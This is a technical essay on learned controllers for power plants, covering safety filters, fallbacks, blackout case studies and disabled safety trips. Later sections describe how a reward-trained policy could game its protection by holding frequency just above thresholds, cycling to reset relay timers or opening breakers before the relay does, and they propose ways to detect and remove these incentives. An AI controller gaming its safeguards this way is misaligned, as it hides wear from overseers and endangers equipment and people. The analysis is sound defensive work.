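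*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a filter meant to prevent line overloads rather than low frequency. The policy could disconnect a line or do nothing. The filter simulated one step ahead and blocked any action that would overload a line. In a test that began with a line failure, an ordinary policy kept a small simulated grid running for an average of 50 steps out of 200. Adding the filter raised this to 158. A two-level controller with the filter lasted all 200 steps. The filter corrected it 0.25 times per run, compared with 23.6 times for the ordinary policy.

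Even so, line loading under the ordinary policy with the filter reached 114% of the limit on average. A filter that can only replace an action with doing nothing cannot relieve a line once a failure has overloaded it. The evidence is also weak. On a larger grid, the ordinary policy survived all 200 steps without the filter, and the preprint still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures.

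None of the three studies controlled real equipment. Each filter was tested with a model that closely matched the simulator or was part of it, so the results show little about how the filter would perform on a real plant that differs from its model.

### When the policy's signal is lost or stuck

A fallback must also take over when the policy stops working. If the policy's computer shuts down, the set-points stop arriving, and the filter can switch to the conventional controller after one missed step. A stuck signal is harder to detect. If the policy sends 18 MW every second during an hour of steady load, the signal looks the same whether the policy is working or frozen. The filter can detect the fault only when the load changes and the set-point doesn't. In a test at Idaho National Laboratory, a controller coped better with losing a learned signal than with a stuck one.

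The policy's program can increase a counter with each new decision, so that the filter can detect when the program has frozen. But a working program may still be reading a frozen sensor, so the filter can also compare the set-points with its own measurements. It can then switch to the fallback if, for example, the load has risen by 5 MW and no set-point has changed within ten seconds.

While the conventional controller is idle, it should track the generators' actual output. Otherwise, its first command may differ greatly from the policy's last one, and the handover itself could disturb the frequency.

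### What the filter leaves to the trip

A filter protects the turbine mainly by making demands on the trip rarer, and it has to prevent most of them to make much difference. In the earlier calculation, ten demands a year led to about 0.0079 accidents a year. A filter that prevented nine out of ten demands would lower this to 0.0032, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5. One that prevented 99 out of 100 would lower it to 0.00042, a reduction by a factor of about 19. The first reductions in demand help little because the accident rate at ten demands a year is already close to its maximum.

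The remaining demands will often come from errors in the filter's model. On the quiet night, the filter accepted two generators at 10 MW each and the battery at 20 MW because it assumed that load shedding would disconnect 20 MW. On a public holiday, the consumers in that block might be using only 5 MW. If the battery then failed, the plant would still be 15 MW short after shedding, and the frequency would keep falling at 2.25 Hz per second. It would reach 57.5 Hz about 0.3 seconds later, although the filter had predicted a minimum of 58.2 Hz. The trip would still protect the turbines, because it responds to the measured frequency and does not rely on the assumed load.

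The filter is part of the control system and should have no more access to the relay than the policy has. IEC 61511 limits the reliability a designer may assume for an ordinary control system, and this limit also applies to the filter unless the owner builds it to the safety standard, however well it performs in simulation.

Engineers should record the filter's corrections as well as the trips. A filter that works well can hide a deteriorating policy, because the frequency stays normal while the filter corrects more of the policy's actions. A jump in the correction rate, like the one from 0.78% to 99.9% in Shamseldein's tests, is a reason to return to the conventional controller and find out what has changed.

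## When the trip works and the system still fails

Every protection setting depends on its designer's assumptions about conditions such as how many generators are running and which faults are likely. If those conditions change, the network can collapse even when a relay measures correctly, waits the right length of time and opens the right breaker. Protection that worked largely as set failed to prevent blackouts in South Australia in 2016 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, and it deepened a power shortage in Great Britain in 2019. None of these events is known to have involved a learned controller, but a learned policy could create similar conditions without altering a relay.

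### An overvoltage that load shedding made worse

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

Voltage on an alternating-current network depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the network and its equipment without doing useful work. Voltage falls near equipment that absorbs reactive power, such as motors, and rises near equipment that supplies it. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded but can supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

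In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Spanish network twice began to oscillate. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, reports that the operators responded by reconnecting ten lines, cutting exports to France and disconnecting some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations died away, but all three measures raised the voltage.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Just after 12:32, large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that this removed about 100 megavars of absorption (a megavar is the reactive-power equivalent of a megawatt). At 12:32:57, an overvoltage relay near Granada disconnected a transformer that was delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars. The voltage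 rose further, and plants delivering another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, followed by 928 MW over the next two seconds.

With so much generation gone, the frequency also fell. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that it reached 48 Hz on a 50 Hz network. Automatic load shedding began to disconnect pumps and consumers. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel found the load-shedding scheme met its requirements. But disconnecting consumers removed motors that had been absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage while generators were already disconnecting because it was too high.

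Load shedding responds to frequency and corrects a shortage of power, but in Iberia overvoltage caused that shortage. Bialek notes that the investigators found the blackout would have happened even with load shedding blocked, so load shedding was not the decisive mistake.

Another fixed setting made the shortage worse. While damping the oscillations, the operators had switched a direct-current link with France to constant-power mode. It therefore kept exporting 1,000 MW as Spain ran short of power, according to the energy blog Watt-Logic, and disconnected only at 12:33:24.

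The generators' own overvoltage relays drove the cascade, and many had poor settings. Spanish rules let the 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so even a relay set at the required limit had little or no margin. Power Magazine reports that some plants set their thresholds below that limit and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips violated the requirements and that some relays measured voltage away from the point where the plant joined the network.

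The Granada relay was on the 220 kV side of its transformer. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the voltage on the 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, well within the Spanish limit. An operator watching the transmission network would have seen no sign that this relay was about to act. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last group disconnected, so it is hard to say how much difference better settings would have made.

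More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. The final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), concludes that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with "significantly higher inertia values". The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already said that inertia that day was above ENTSO-E's recommendation. The operator has an interest in the question, but the independent simulations also suggest that a lack of inertia was not the cause.

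### A frequency that fell too fast

During a severe storm on 28 September 2016, South Australia lost the Heywood Interconnector, its main link to the rest of the eastern Australian grid. The whole state blacked out. The market operator, AEMO, concluded that collapse was inevitable once the state had separated from the rest of the grid.

The link had failed before without this result. *AEMO releases final report into SA* (2017) quotes a passage in which AEMO compared the event with three earlier ones and named lower inertia as the key difference. Fewer synchronous generators were running, so inertia was lower and the frequency fell much faster. Load shedding could not stop the fall before the frequency passed 47 Hz. Much the same happens on the example plant when its inertia constant is 1 second.

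Seven months earlier, AEMO and ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, had warned in *Renewable Energy Integration in South Australia* (2016) that the changing mix of generation made the system more susceptible to rapid changes in frequency after a separation. They expected that a separation while the state was importing power could trigger load shedding. They were right about the danger, but the frequency fell too fast for load shedding to work.

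### Small generators that disconnected together

On 9 August 2019, about 1.1 million customers in Britain lost power, although the network as a whole kept running. Lightning struck a transmission line shortly before 16:53. The line's protection cleared the fault in about 0.1 seconds, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. By then, the network had lost far more generation than the line's brief outage could explain. Bialek (2019) gives the losses by cause.

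| What disconnected or cut its output | Power lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators | 150 MW | Relays that detect a jump in the voltage's phase |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | Incorrect control settings |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 MW | Speed signals that disagreed |
| More small generators | 350 MW | Relays that detect a fast change in frequency |

These losses add up to 1,481 MW. The system operator, National Grid ESO, was holding 1,000 MW of automatic backup, enough to cover the largest single loss the rules required it to plan for. More units then tripped at Little Barford, bringing the total to 1,878 MW, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Batteries and the blackout*. Load shedding disconnected its first block of demand at 48.8 Hz, and the frequency recovered within a few minutes.

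The relays in the last row of the table were meant to protect repair crews. When a fault cuts off part of a local network, a small generator may keep that part live and endanger them. Frequency usually changes quickly in a small isolated network, so many generators had relays that treated a change faster than 0.125 Hz per second as a sign of isolation. In August 2019, the frequency of the whole British network was changing that fast. The relays measured it correctly and disconnected generators that were still attached to a network short of power.

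The swing equation shows what that setting took for granted. For a sudden loss of 1,131 MW, the sum of the first three rows, to stay below 0.125 Hz per second, the network's rotors must store at least

$$E = \frac{50 \times 1{,}131}{2 \times 0.125} \approx 226{,}000 \text{ megajoules}$$

With less stored energy, one large disturbance can trip every generator with this setting. MacIver, Bell and Nedd (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, describe a programme to raise the threshold to 1 Hz per second for most generators, which would lower the required stored energy by a factor of eight. However, the higher threshold makes the relays slower to detect real isolation.

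The danger came from giving hundreds of small generators the same threshold. The operator never treated their combined output as one possible loss when it sized its backup. A single badly set relay would have disconnected only a few megawatts.

Load shedding also disconnected some of the equipment that was supporting the grid. According to the UK government's *GB Power System* (2019), the first stage disconnected about 973 MW of load, but some 600 MW of small generation, which may have been on the same circuits, went off at about the same time. If all of it was on those circuits, shedding reduced the shortage by only about 370 MW. *What does the power outage on 9 August 2019 tell us* adds that the disconnected circuits can include batteries and other units supporting the frequency. The Iberian panel recommends reverse-power blocking, which keeps a circuit connected if it is sending power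 into the network when shedding begins.

### Shutting down one generator

The example plant's policy could black out the site in a similar way, with the trip intact and every setting unchanged. Suppose the owner adds 15 MW of solar panels. Their inverters have a factory setting, meant for public networks, that disconnects them if the frequency changes faster than 1 Hz per second. At midday the generators supply 53 MW of the 80 MW load, the panels 15 MW and the battery 12 MW.

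The operators used to run all four generators at this time of day. The policy shuts down the fourth to save fuel, because three can supply 53 MW. The three running machines store 300 megajoules, above the 200-megajoule minimum that the safety filter enforces, when the battery's converter fails.

| | Four generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy | 400 MJ | 300 MJ |
| Initial fall in frequency | 0.9 Hz per second | 1.2 Hz per second |
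| Solar panels | Stay connected | Disconnect |
| Power lost in total | 12 MW | 27 MW |
| Shortage just after shedding 20 MW | None | About 6 MW |
| Lowest frequency if no generator trips | About 58.8 Hz | About 57.1 Hz |

The calculation assumes that each generator can raise its output by 0.5 MW per second, as in the earlier examples, and that the panels disconnect almost at once. With four generators, the site temporarily loses 20 MW of load. With three, the frequency falls below 57.5 Hz a little over two seconds after the fault, the generators trip and the site loses power. A second block of load shedding might have prevented the blackout, but it hadn't been needed with four generators running.

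Operators habitually ran four generators, and the protection had come to depend on this, though no one had written it down. The policy's simulator probably modelled the panels as a source that follows the sun and left out their relays, so training would have accounted for the fuel saved by running fewer generators but not for the risk.

A voltage problem could escape notice even more easily, because neither the policy's reward nor the under-frequency trip depends on voltage. Suppose that on a quiet night the site's underground cables supply 17 megavars and its motors absorb 6, which leaves 11 for the generators. If each generator can absorb 7, two are enough and again satisfy the filter's minimum. Then the battery fails, and load shedding disconnects motors that were absorbing 4 megavars. The two generators now need to absorb 15 megavars but can absorb only 14, so the voltage climbs as the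 frequency recovers. A third generator would have provided ample margin. The battery's converter could also have absorbed some reactive power if the battery hadn't failed.

The Spanish operators followed an agreed protocol to reduce the oscillations, and it worked, but the harm appeared in a different quantity. A policy rewarded in training for steady frequency and low fuel cost can make the same mistake every day and still score well until a fault occurs.

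### Signs that a setting no longer fits

Stored energy is the easiest sign to watch. A computer can add it up every second from the breaker positions and each machine's rating. The average is of little use, so engineers should compare the lowest values, and the time spent near them, with records from before the policy took over. In the midday example, a shift from 400 to 300 megajoules would have stood out within days.

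Past disturbances provide a check that doesn't rely on breaker positions. If a known amount of load, $\Delta P$, switches on and the frequency starts to fall at a rate $R$, the rotors store about

$$E = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2R}$$

When a 5 MW motor starts on the example plant, the frequency should first fall at about 0.38 Hz per second with four generators running, 0.5 with three and 0.75 with two. Engineers have to measure this rate in the first fraction of a second, before the governors respond, and the motor's starting current makes any single estimate rough. But the same motor may start every morning, which lets engineers compare many starts. If the frequency dips become steeper over several months, the plant is running with less inertia than before.

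Reserve should be measured against the largest fault plus everything that fault would cause to disconnect. With three generators on, the plant has 22 MVA of spare capacity, which looks ample for the loss of a 12 MW battery but falls short of the 27 MW lost if the solar panels disconnect as well. Britain's 1,000 MW reserve covered a large single loss but did not allow for relays disconnecting small generators too.

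Engineers should measure and record the power flowing into each load-shedding block. A circuit with 20 MW of load and 8 MW of solar generation provides only 12 MW of relief when its breaker opens, and less on a holiday, when load is lower.

Voltage takes more work. Albustami and Taha propose calculating, for each event that might happen next, the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the time the relay would take to act. They stress using the voltage the relay itself measures, which at Granada differed from the voltage on the transmission network. In their simulations, which included a 2,000-node network built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that set off a second trip within that time. It has not yet been proven in a control room, and it depends on knowing the relay settings. The approach should also work for frequency, and a small site has few enough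 relays for an engineer to list them all.

Small unexplained trips are another warning. The American research institute EPRI describes frequent overvoltage disconnections of generators and consumers in Spain as symptoms of a systemic problem. The Iberian panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation. On the example plant, if one bank of panels drops out when a motor starts, it would be worth spending a morning finding out why, even though the policy makes up the missing power within seconds.

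Alarms can miss these signs if they are set to respond too slowly. Europe's official scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. In Spain, the voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage behind the blackout did not count, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

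### Limits that keep the settings valid

A fixed minimum of stored energy did not protect the plant at midday, because the safe minimum depends on how much power a single fault can remove. If $R$ is now the lowest rate of change at which any relay disconnects useful equipment, and $E$ is the energy stored in the machines that remain after the fault, the largest loss the plant can accept is

$$\Delta P_{\max} = \frac{2RE}{f_0}$$

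With the inverters set at 1 Hz per second, the plant can lose 13.3 MW from the battery with four generators running, 10 MW with three and 6.7 MW with two. The policy could therefore have shut down the fourth generator and stayed safe against a battery failure by limiting the battery to 10 MW and taking the other 2 MW from the generators. This would have kept nearly all of the fuel saving.

A generator can fail too, and the plant then loses its stored energy as well as its output. If one of four machines sharing 53 MW trips, the plant loses about 13 MW and has 300 megajoules left, which is enough to keep the panels connected through a loss of only 10 MW. The panels would disconnect even if every generator had been running beforehand, so no rule about how many generators must run can make this inverter setting safe. The owner has to change the setting, which is possible because an isolated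 site has no public network to be cut off from. At 3 Hz per second, the panels would stay connected after the loss of one machine out of four or, narrowly, one out of three.

Britain changed its relays, while AEMC, which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, introduced requirements on inertia, system strength and emergency frequency control after the 2016 blackout. A site that installs a learned policy probably needs both corrected relays and limits on the policy. Correcting the relays first widens the range in which the policy can safely operate, and the limits then keep it within that range.

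The policy also needs limits on quantities that its reward leaves out. On the example plant, enough generators should always be running to absorb the cables' reactive power after load shedding disconnects the motors, which means three on the quiet night. The battery's converter should adjust its reactive power to the voltage instead of keeping it in fixed proportion to its output. A cap on how fast set-points can change would also help, because the large Spanish plants changed their output faster than anyone could switch a reactor by hand.

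All these limits belong in the safety filter as fixed rules, calculated from the relay settings and the current state of the plant. Someone also has to keep the rules up to date, and a practical way to do this is to record, beside each relay setting, the conditions it depends on. For the plant's load shedding, the entry might list a block of at least 20 MW, no single fault larger than that, and a frequency that falls no faster than 5.4 Hz per second. Whoever retrains the policy, adds solar panels or moves a motor to another circuit can then check the change against the list. In the midday example, the engineer who installed the panels would have had to record 1 Hz per second and ask how many generators that required.

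## How trips are disabled or circumvented

A correctly set relay provides no protection while it is out of service. Staff sometimes switch a trip off and forget about it, or remove it because the controller seems reliable. Intruders can also reach it through a network. Even with the trip in service, a learned policy can wear out a turbine without ever triggering it.

### A test that disabled the switch

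On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with petrol. A gauge measured the level and fed three alarms in the control room. An independent high-level switch, set above those alarms, was meant to close the inlet valves automatically. The gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning, the switch also failed, and the tank began to overflow at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

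In *Buncefield* (2011), the official account of the causes, the two British regulators that make up the Competent Authority for such sites traced the dead switch to a missing padlock. The switch had a check lever, which staff raised to test the alarm and then returned to the horizontal. The lever could also be lowered, a position intended for tanks where the switch guards against a low level, but on this tank that disabled the switch. The padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers apparently thought it was for preventing tampering and left it off. After each periodic test, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

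So the switch could pass a test and be useless an hour later. The earlier formula for a trip's average probability of failure, $\lambda T/2$, leaves this out because it assumes that tests do no harm. If a fraction $q$ of tests leave the trip disabled until the next one, the average is roughly

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} + q$$

If one test in 100 on the example plant ends this way, the figure with yearly tests rises from 0.0044 to 0.0144. Monthly tests reduce it only to about 0.0104, because they shrink the first term but not the second.

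The remedy is to end every test with a check that the trip is back in service, preferably by someone other than the tester. On the example plant, that person would confirm that the test leads are out, that the relay's reading matches another instrument's, and that the supervision circuit shows a complete path to the breaker coil. Equipment with no disabled position is better still. After the fire, the switch's maker added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal.

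### Bypasses with an end time

The depot also ran tanks when staff knew their switches weren't working. They knew by the first week of April 2004 that the switch on this tank wasn't working, but the tank stayed in use and the new switch didn't arrive until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had run without a switch for at least nine months.

On the example plant, nine months without a working trip at 0.1 demands a year would mean an expected 0.075 unprotected events, about 170 times the normal figure for a whole year. If the policy caused ten demands a year, the first unprotected event would come after about five weeks on average.

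A time-limited permit makes it harder for a temporary bypass to become permanent. It lists the trip being bypassed, the reason, the person responsible, the compensating measure and the time the bypass ends. Eight hours is a sensible limit for most relay work. An extension should need approval from someone more senior who isn't responsible for keeping production going. A third extension is a sign that the site has begun to treat the bypass as normal.

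People lose track of paperwork, so the bypass switch should also have its own contact, wired to an alarm that returns at the start of every shift, because the next crew may not know about the bypass. At Buncefield, supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes of unpaid time for a handover, and the form they filled in covered only one of the three pipelines. A timer can also end the bypass automatically, but it should give a few minutes' warning, because a relay that returns to service with a technician's test signal still connected will trip the generator.

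A compensating measure has to act as fast as the accident develops. A person watching the Buncefield tank would have had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow. On the example plant, the trip opens the breaker in 0.28 seconds, so posting someone beside a frequency meter would not help. A second relay that stays in service is a substitute. Without one, the staff can make a demand on the trip less likely by handing control from the policy to the conventional controller, running all four generators and keeping the battery's output low. They should also bypass only one generator's trip at a time.

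### Limits that loosen by degrees

The three gauge alarms at Buncefield were meant to make supervisors intervene. According to the Competent Authority, the eight supervisors instead relied on them to control the filling, each in their own way. Sometimes they let the level pass the "high" alarm. Less often, when storage space was short, they let it reach or pass the "high-high" alarm. The written procedures gave no guidance on when this was acceptable.

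The pressures that led to this had built up over years. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and supervisors could not control the flow in two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of these two rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The gauge on the tank had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not always log the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

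An under-frequency relay's settings can drift in the same way. Suppose unwanted trips lead engineers to lengthen the delay at 57.5 Hz by half a second four times, raising the total time to open the breaker from 0.28 to 2.28 seconds. If the frequency falls to about 57.0 Hz, where General Electric's 1974 curve allows the blades seven seconds over their lifetime, one event uses up to a third of that allowance instead of 4%. Each change added only seven percentage points, which looks harmless when compared with the previous setting.

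Engineers should therefore review all previous changes before approving another. A temporary setting should expire, as a bypass does. The regulators' advice on operating practice also applies here. When staff have to work outside the normal limits, they should record it and management should review it.

### The fault that interlocks had hidden

Owners may permanently remove a safeguard if, after a long clean record, they believe they no longer need it. The standard cautionary example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer decided not to duplicate all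 of these on the new machine and relied more on software.

That software, part of which came from earlier models, contained a timing fault. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an operator changed the treatment mode and finished editing within that time, the screen showed the new mode while part of the machine kept the settings for the old one. In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads but received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 to a small area in under a second. The same fault injured a second man at the clinic three weeks later, and both patients died.

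The Therac-20 had the same software fault. Ever since the centre at the University of Chicago had acquired its Therac-20, the machine's fuses and breakers had tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using it, then not at all for months. Nobody connected the trips to a software fault until after the Texas accidents, when the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings were triggering it. The fault had never hurt anyone there because the protective circuits had kept the beam off each time.

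The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By the same calculation used earlier for the plant, 500 treatments without an accident rule out only accident rates above about one in 170. Yet the manufacturer's safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, without justifying the number.

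Four years of operation without turbine damage test a policy and its overrides together, so they don't show that the policy is safe on its own, though an owner with such a record may be tempted by the same argument. The log of overrides is the first place to look for faults in the policy.

The manufacturer's first correction plan for the Therac-25 added a circuit that shuts off the beam independently of the software and that only administrative staff can reset. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that a later change doesn't undo a safeguard by accident. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that the hardware backups still in use are often controlled by software, so a "hardware" label on a drawing doesn't prove that a backup is independent. An auditor of the example plant should follow the trip signal from the voltage transformer to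 the breaker coil and check that no part of it passes through the controller.

### Intruders at the safety controllers

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which are meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. A 2022 FBI notice, published by its Internet Crime Complaint Center, dates the attacks to June and August and repeats the US government's attribution to a Russian state research institute. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) identifies the site as a Saudi refinery.

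The plant's shutdown revealed the intrusion. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* calls the shutdown accidental and the attackers' goal unclear. SecurityWeek reported early on that the malware had caused the shutdown, and quoted a security firm that thought Iran was probably responsible. The later official attribution conflicts with that view, so the first accounts of such an event deserve some caution.

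Tampering with a safety controller can make it trip for no reason, which everybody notices. It can also prevent a necessary trip, and that might stay hidden until the next test or emergency. The two-month gap between June and August suggests that the plant's staff did not recognise the first attack as an attack.

The main lesson for the example plant is to restrict write access to the relay. The relay already sends its readings out and accepts no commands from the plant network. It should also accept new settings only when someone turns a physical key on its front panel. The key switch should have a contact wired directly to a separate alarm, because an intruder who controls the relay's software could suppress any alarm it generates. After any authorised change, a second engineer should compare the settings with a copy stored off the network. The periodic signal test provides an independent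 check because it measures how the relay responds and doesn't rely on the relay's own reports.

A learned controller makes separate networks more important because it tends to add network connections. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, retrained their controller daily on the latest plant data and point to cloud-connected building systems as a way to carry out its decisions. A power plant run like this would have a permanent path from outside computers into its control network. That path may be acceptable for set-points, which the safety filter checks, with the trip as a backup, but it must not reach the relay.

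Staff also need to treat an unexplained trip as possible evidence of tampering. Before they reset the latch, they should save the relay's event record and compare its settings and software with the stored copies. A crew that dismisses the trip as a nuisance and restarts the generator could lose the only sign of an intrusion.

### Running just above a limit

A policy with no access to the relay can still get around it through the plant, if the reward favours low frequency. On the example plant, it might. Motors draw less power as they slow down, so a lower frequency saves fuel. Suppose the 80 MW load falls by 2 MW for each hertz, and a megawatt-hour of electricity costs 100 dollars in fuel. Running $x$ hertz below 60 then saves $200x$ dollars an hour. If the reward's deviation term costs $Wx^2$ dollars an hour, the net gain is

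$$200x - Wx^2$$

which is largest at $x = 100/W$.

| Weight $W$, in dollars per hour per Hz² | Best steady frequency |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59.9 Hz |
| 200 | 59.5 Hz |
| 100 | 59.0 Hz |
| 50 | 58.0 Hz |

With $W$ = 50, the policy can't reach its best frequency without triggering load shedding at 59.0 Hz. If the reward penalizes unsupplied load heavily enough, the policy does best by holding the frequency just above 59.0 Hz. But General Electric's 1974 curve limits a turbine to about 3.3 hours at that frequency over its lifetime. The policy would use up those hours in one night and save about 660 dollars of fuel, without causing a trip or disconnecting any consumers.

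A whole night at 59 Hz would be obvious on a frequency chart. Running low for 20 minutes at each morning's peak would be harder to notice, yet it avoids starting another generator and uses up the same allowance in ten days. Running low also leaves no margin for ordinary disturbances. With four generators on, starting a 5 MW motor lowers the frequency by about half a hertz before the governors catch up. That drop is harmless from 60 Hz but triggers load shedding from just above 59.0 Hz. A policy trained with enough motor starts would therefore keep the frequency higher at busy times and would be most likely to run low in quiet hours.

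The training algorithm keeps whatever behaviour earned more reward, and this reward includes fuel but not blade fatigue, so none of this involves an intention to evade the trip. The supervisors at Buncefield, who filled tanks by the alarms, knew what the alarms were for, whereas a policy that settles just above 59.0 Hz need not contain any representation of a turbine blade.

### Dips that reset the timer

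The owner might respond by adding a relay stage that disconnects the generator after three minutes below 59.2 Hz. If its timer resets whenever the frequency recovers, the policy can avoid a trip indefinitely by holding the frequency just above 59.0 Hz for 170 seconds, raising it above 59.2 Hz for ten seconds, and repeating the cycle. The frequency is then low 94% of the time, so the new stage only extends the time it takes to use up the blades' allowance from 3.3 hours to 3.5.

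To do this well, a policy needs a measure of how long the frequency has been low. Including the trip's timer in the state, as recommended earlier, provides it. Leaving the timer out would be a poor fix, because the policy would be worse at avoiding genuine trips, and one with a memory of recent readings could infer the time anyway.

The policy cannot use this kind of timing against the main trip at 57.5 Hz, because the relay acts 0.2 seconds after the frequency crosses the threshold and the policy makes only one decision a second. On networks where the delay is 5 to 20 seconds, the same policy could make 5 to 20 decisions before the timer ran out.

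A policy that is allowed to disconnect generators might also avoid the latch by opening a breaker just before the relay would. It could then reconnect the generator without waiting for anyone to inspect it. The control logic should therefore treat any disconnection at low frequency as a trip and require the same manual reset.

### How much of this anyone has seen

The reasons to expect such behaviour come from theory and simulation, not from reports from working plants. The theory is fairly strong. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a known property of constrained decision problems. If the constraint limits the reward the best policy can get, that policy lies exactly on the constraint's boundary. Under a limit on average turbine wear, such a policy would cause as much wear as the limit allowed.

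Policies trained with standard gradient methods tend to settle inside the permitted region, and the new method is designed to push them to its edge. On a simulated navigation task, it earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and stayed closer to the limit. A better training algorithm could therefore increase wear on a plant without any change to the reward function.

The closest parallel involving frequency is the simulated microgrid described earlier, where dips ended close to the limit. However, those networks learned by imitation, not from a reward.

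Simulators can contain the same loopholes as relays. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) worked with a widely used grid simulator that disconnects a line after three consecutive five-minute steps of overload. Because the steps must be consecutive, a line could be overloaded for two steps out of every three and never disconnect. The simulator also locks out a line for at least ten steps after a forced disconnection, since a real line would need inspection, but for only three steps if the controller disconnects it. A controller could therefore shorten the lockout by disconnecting the line just before the protection does. Lehna and colleagues call this an imbalance in the game mechanics, but the existence of a loophole doesn't show that a policy used it. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological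 Control* (2025) lists similar settings, along with a higher threshold at which a line disconnects immediately, which limits how severe each overload can be but not how often overloads recur.

The plant evidence is thin. Luo and colleagues ran their controller on real cooling equipment at a university and at a mixed commercial building, where it cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. It chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use from those it expected to stay within the plant's limits. An action qualified only if

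$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted extreme value of a reading, $\sigma$ the disagreement among several neural networks about that value, $u$ the limit and $\alpha$ a safety factor. This rule restricts how far a reading goes but not how long it stays near the limit. The margin $\alpha\sigma$ also shrinks as the networks come to agree, so more data could bring the plant closer to its limits. That is an inference from the formula and not something the team reported as a problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The published accounts from Yokkaichi don't settle the question either.

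### Taking away the gain

The simplest countermeasure is to deduct the cost of blade wear from the policy's reward. Suppose repairing the blades costs 2 million dollars, and the deduction is that sum multiplied by the fraction of blade life used. An hour at 59.0 Hz then costs about 600,000 dollars and saves 200 dollars. Even if the repair estimate were a thousand times too low, the deduction would be about 600 dollars, which still exceeds the saving and removes the incentive.

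The policy may then move to the next boundary. The 1974 curve sets no limit down to 59.4 Hz, so with a small $W$ the policy would settle at that frequency. This spares the blades, but it leaves only 0.4 Hz before load shedding begins. Raising $W$ to 1,000 would bring the frequency back to 59.9 Hz.

The turbine also needs a time-accumulation relay, in case the reward contains other mistakes. An allowance of 3.3 hours over 30 years comes to 6.6 minutes a year. The owner shouldn't make this time freely available to the policy, which might use all of it to save fuel and leave none for real disturbances. It is better to reserve the allowance for faults and set an alarm at, say, one minute of low-frequency running in a year without a fault. The alarm has to come well before the relay's final limit, because the blades are already due for inspection when they reach it.

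The policy should also be unable to influence any of the relay's measurements except the frequency itself. Very low voltage can block an under-frequency relay, and it also reduces the power that many loads draw. If the owner later let the policy set the generators' voltage, the same fuel-saving objective that led it to lower the frequency could lead it to lower the voltage toward the level that blocks the trip. Other protection would probably act first, because that level is far below normal. A fixed lower limit on the voltage set-points, enforced outside the policy, removes the need to rely on that protection.

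Finally, someone has to review every near-trip, when a timer started and then reset. The durations are more informative than the count. Ordinary disturbances produce dips of many lengths, with fewer long ones than short ones. If a three-minute timer started 40 times in a month and 30 of the dips lasted between 165 and 180 seconds, the clustering is probably not due to chance, and the controller may be avoiding the trip. An unusual amount of time spent just above a frequency threshold is a similar sign. Engineers should compare both patterns before and after each retraining, even if only the training algorithm changed.
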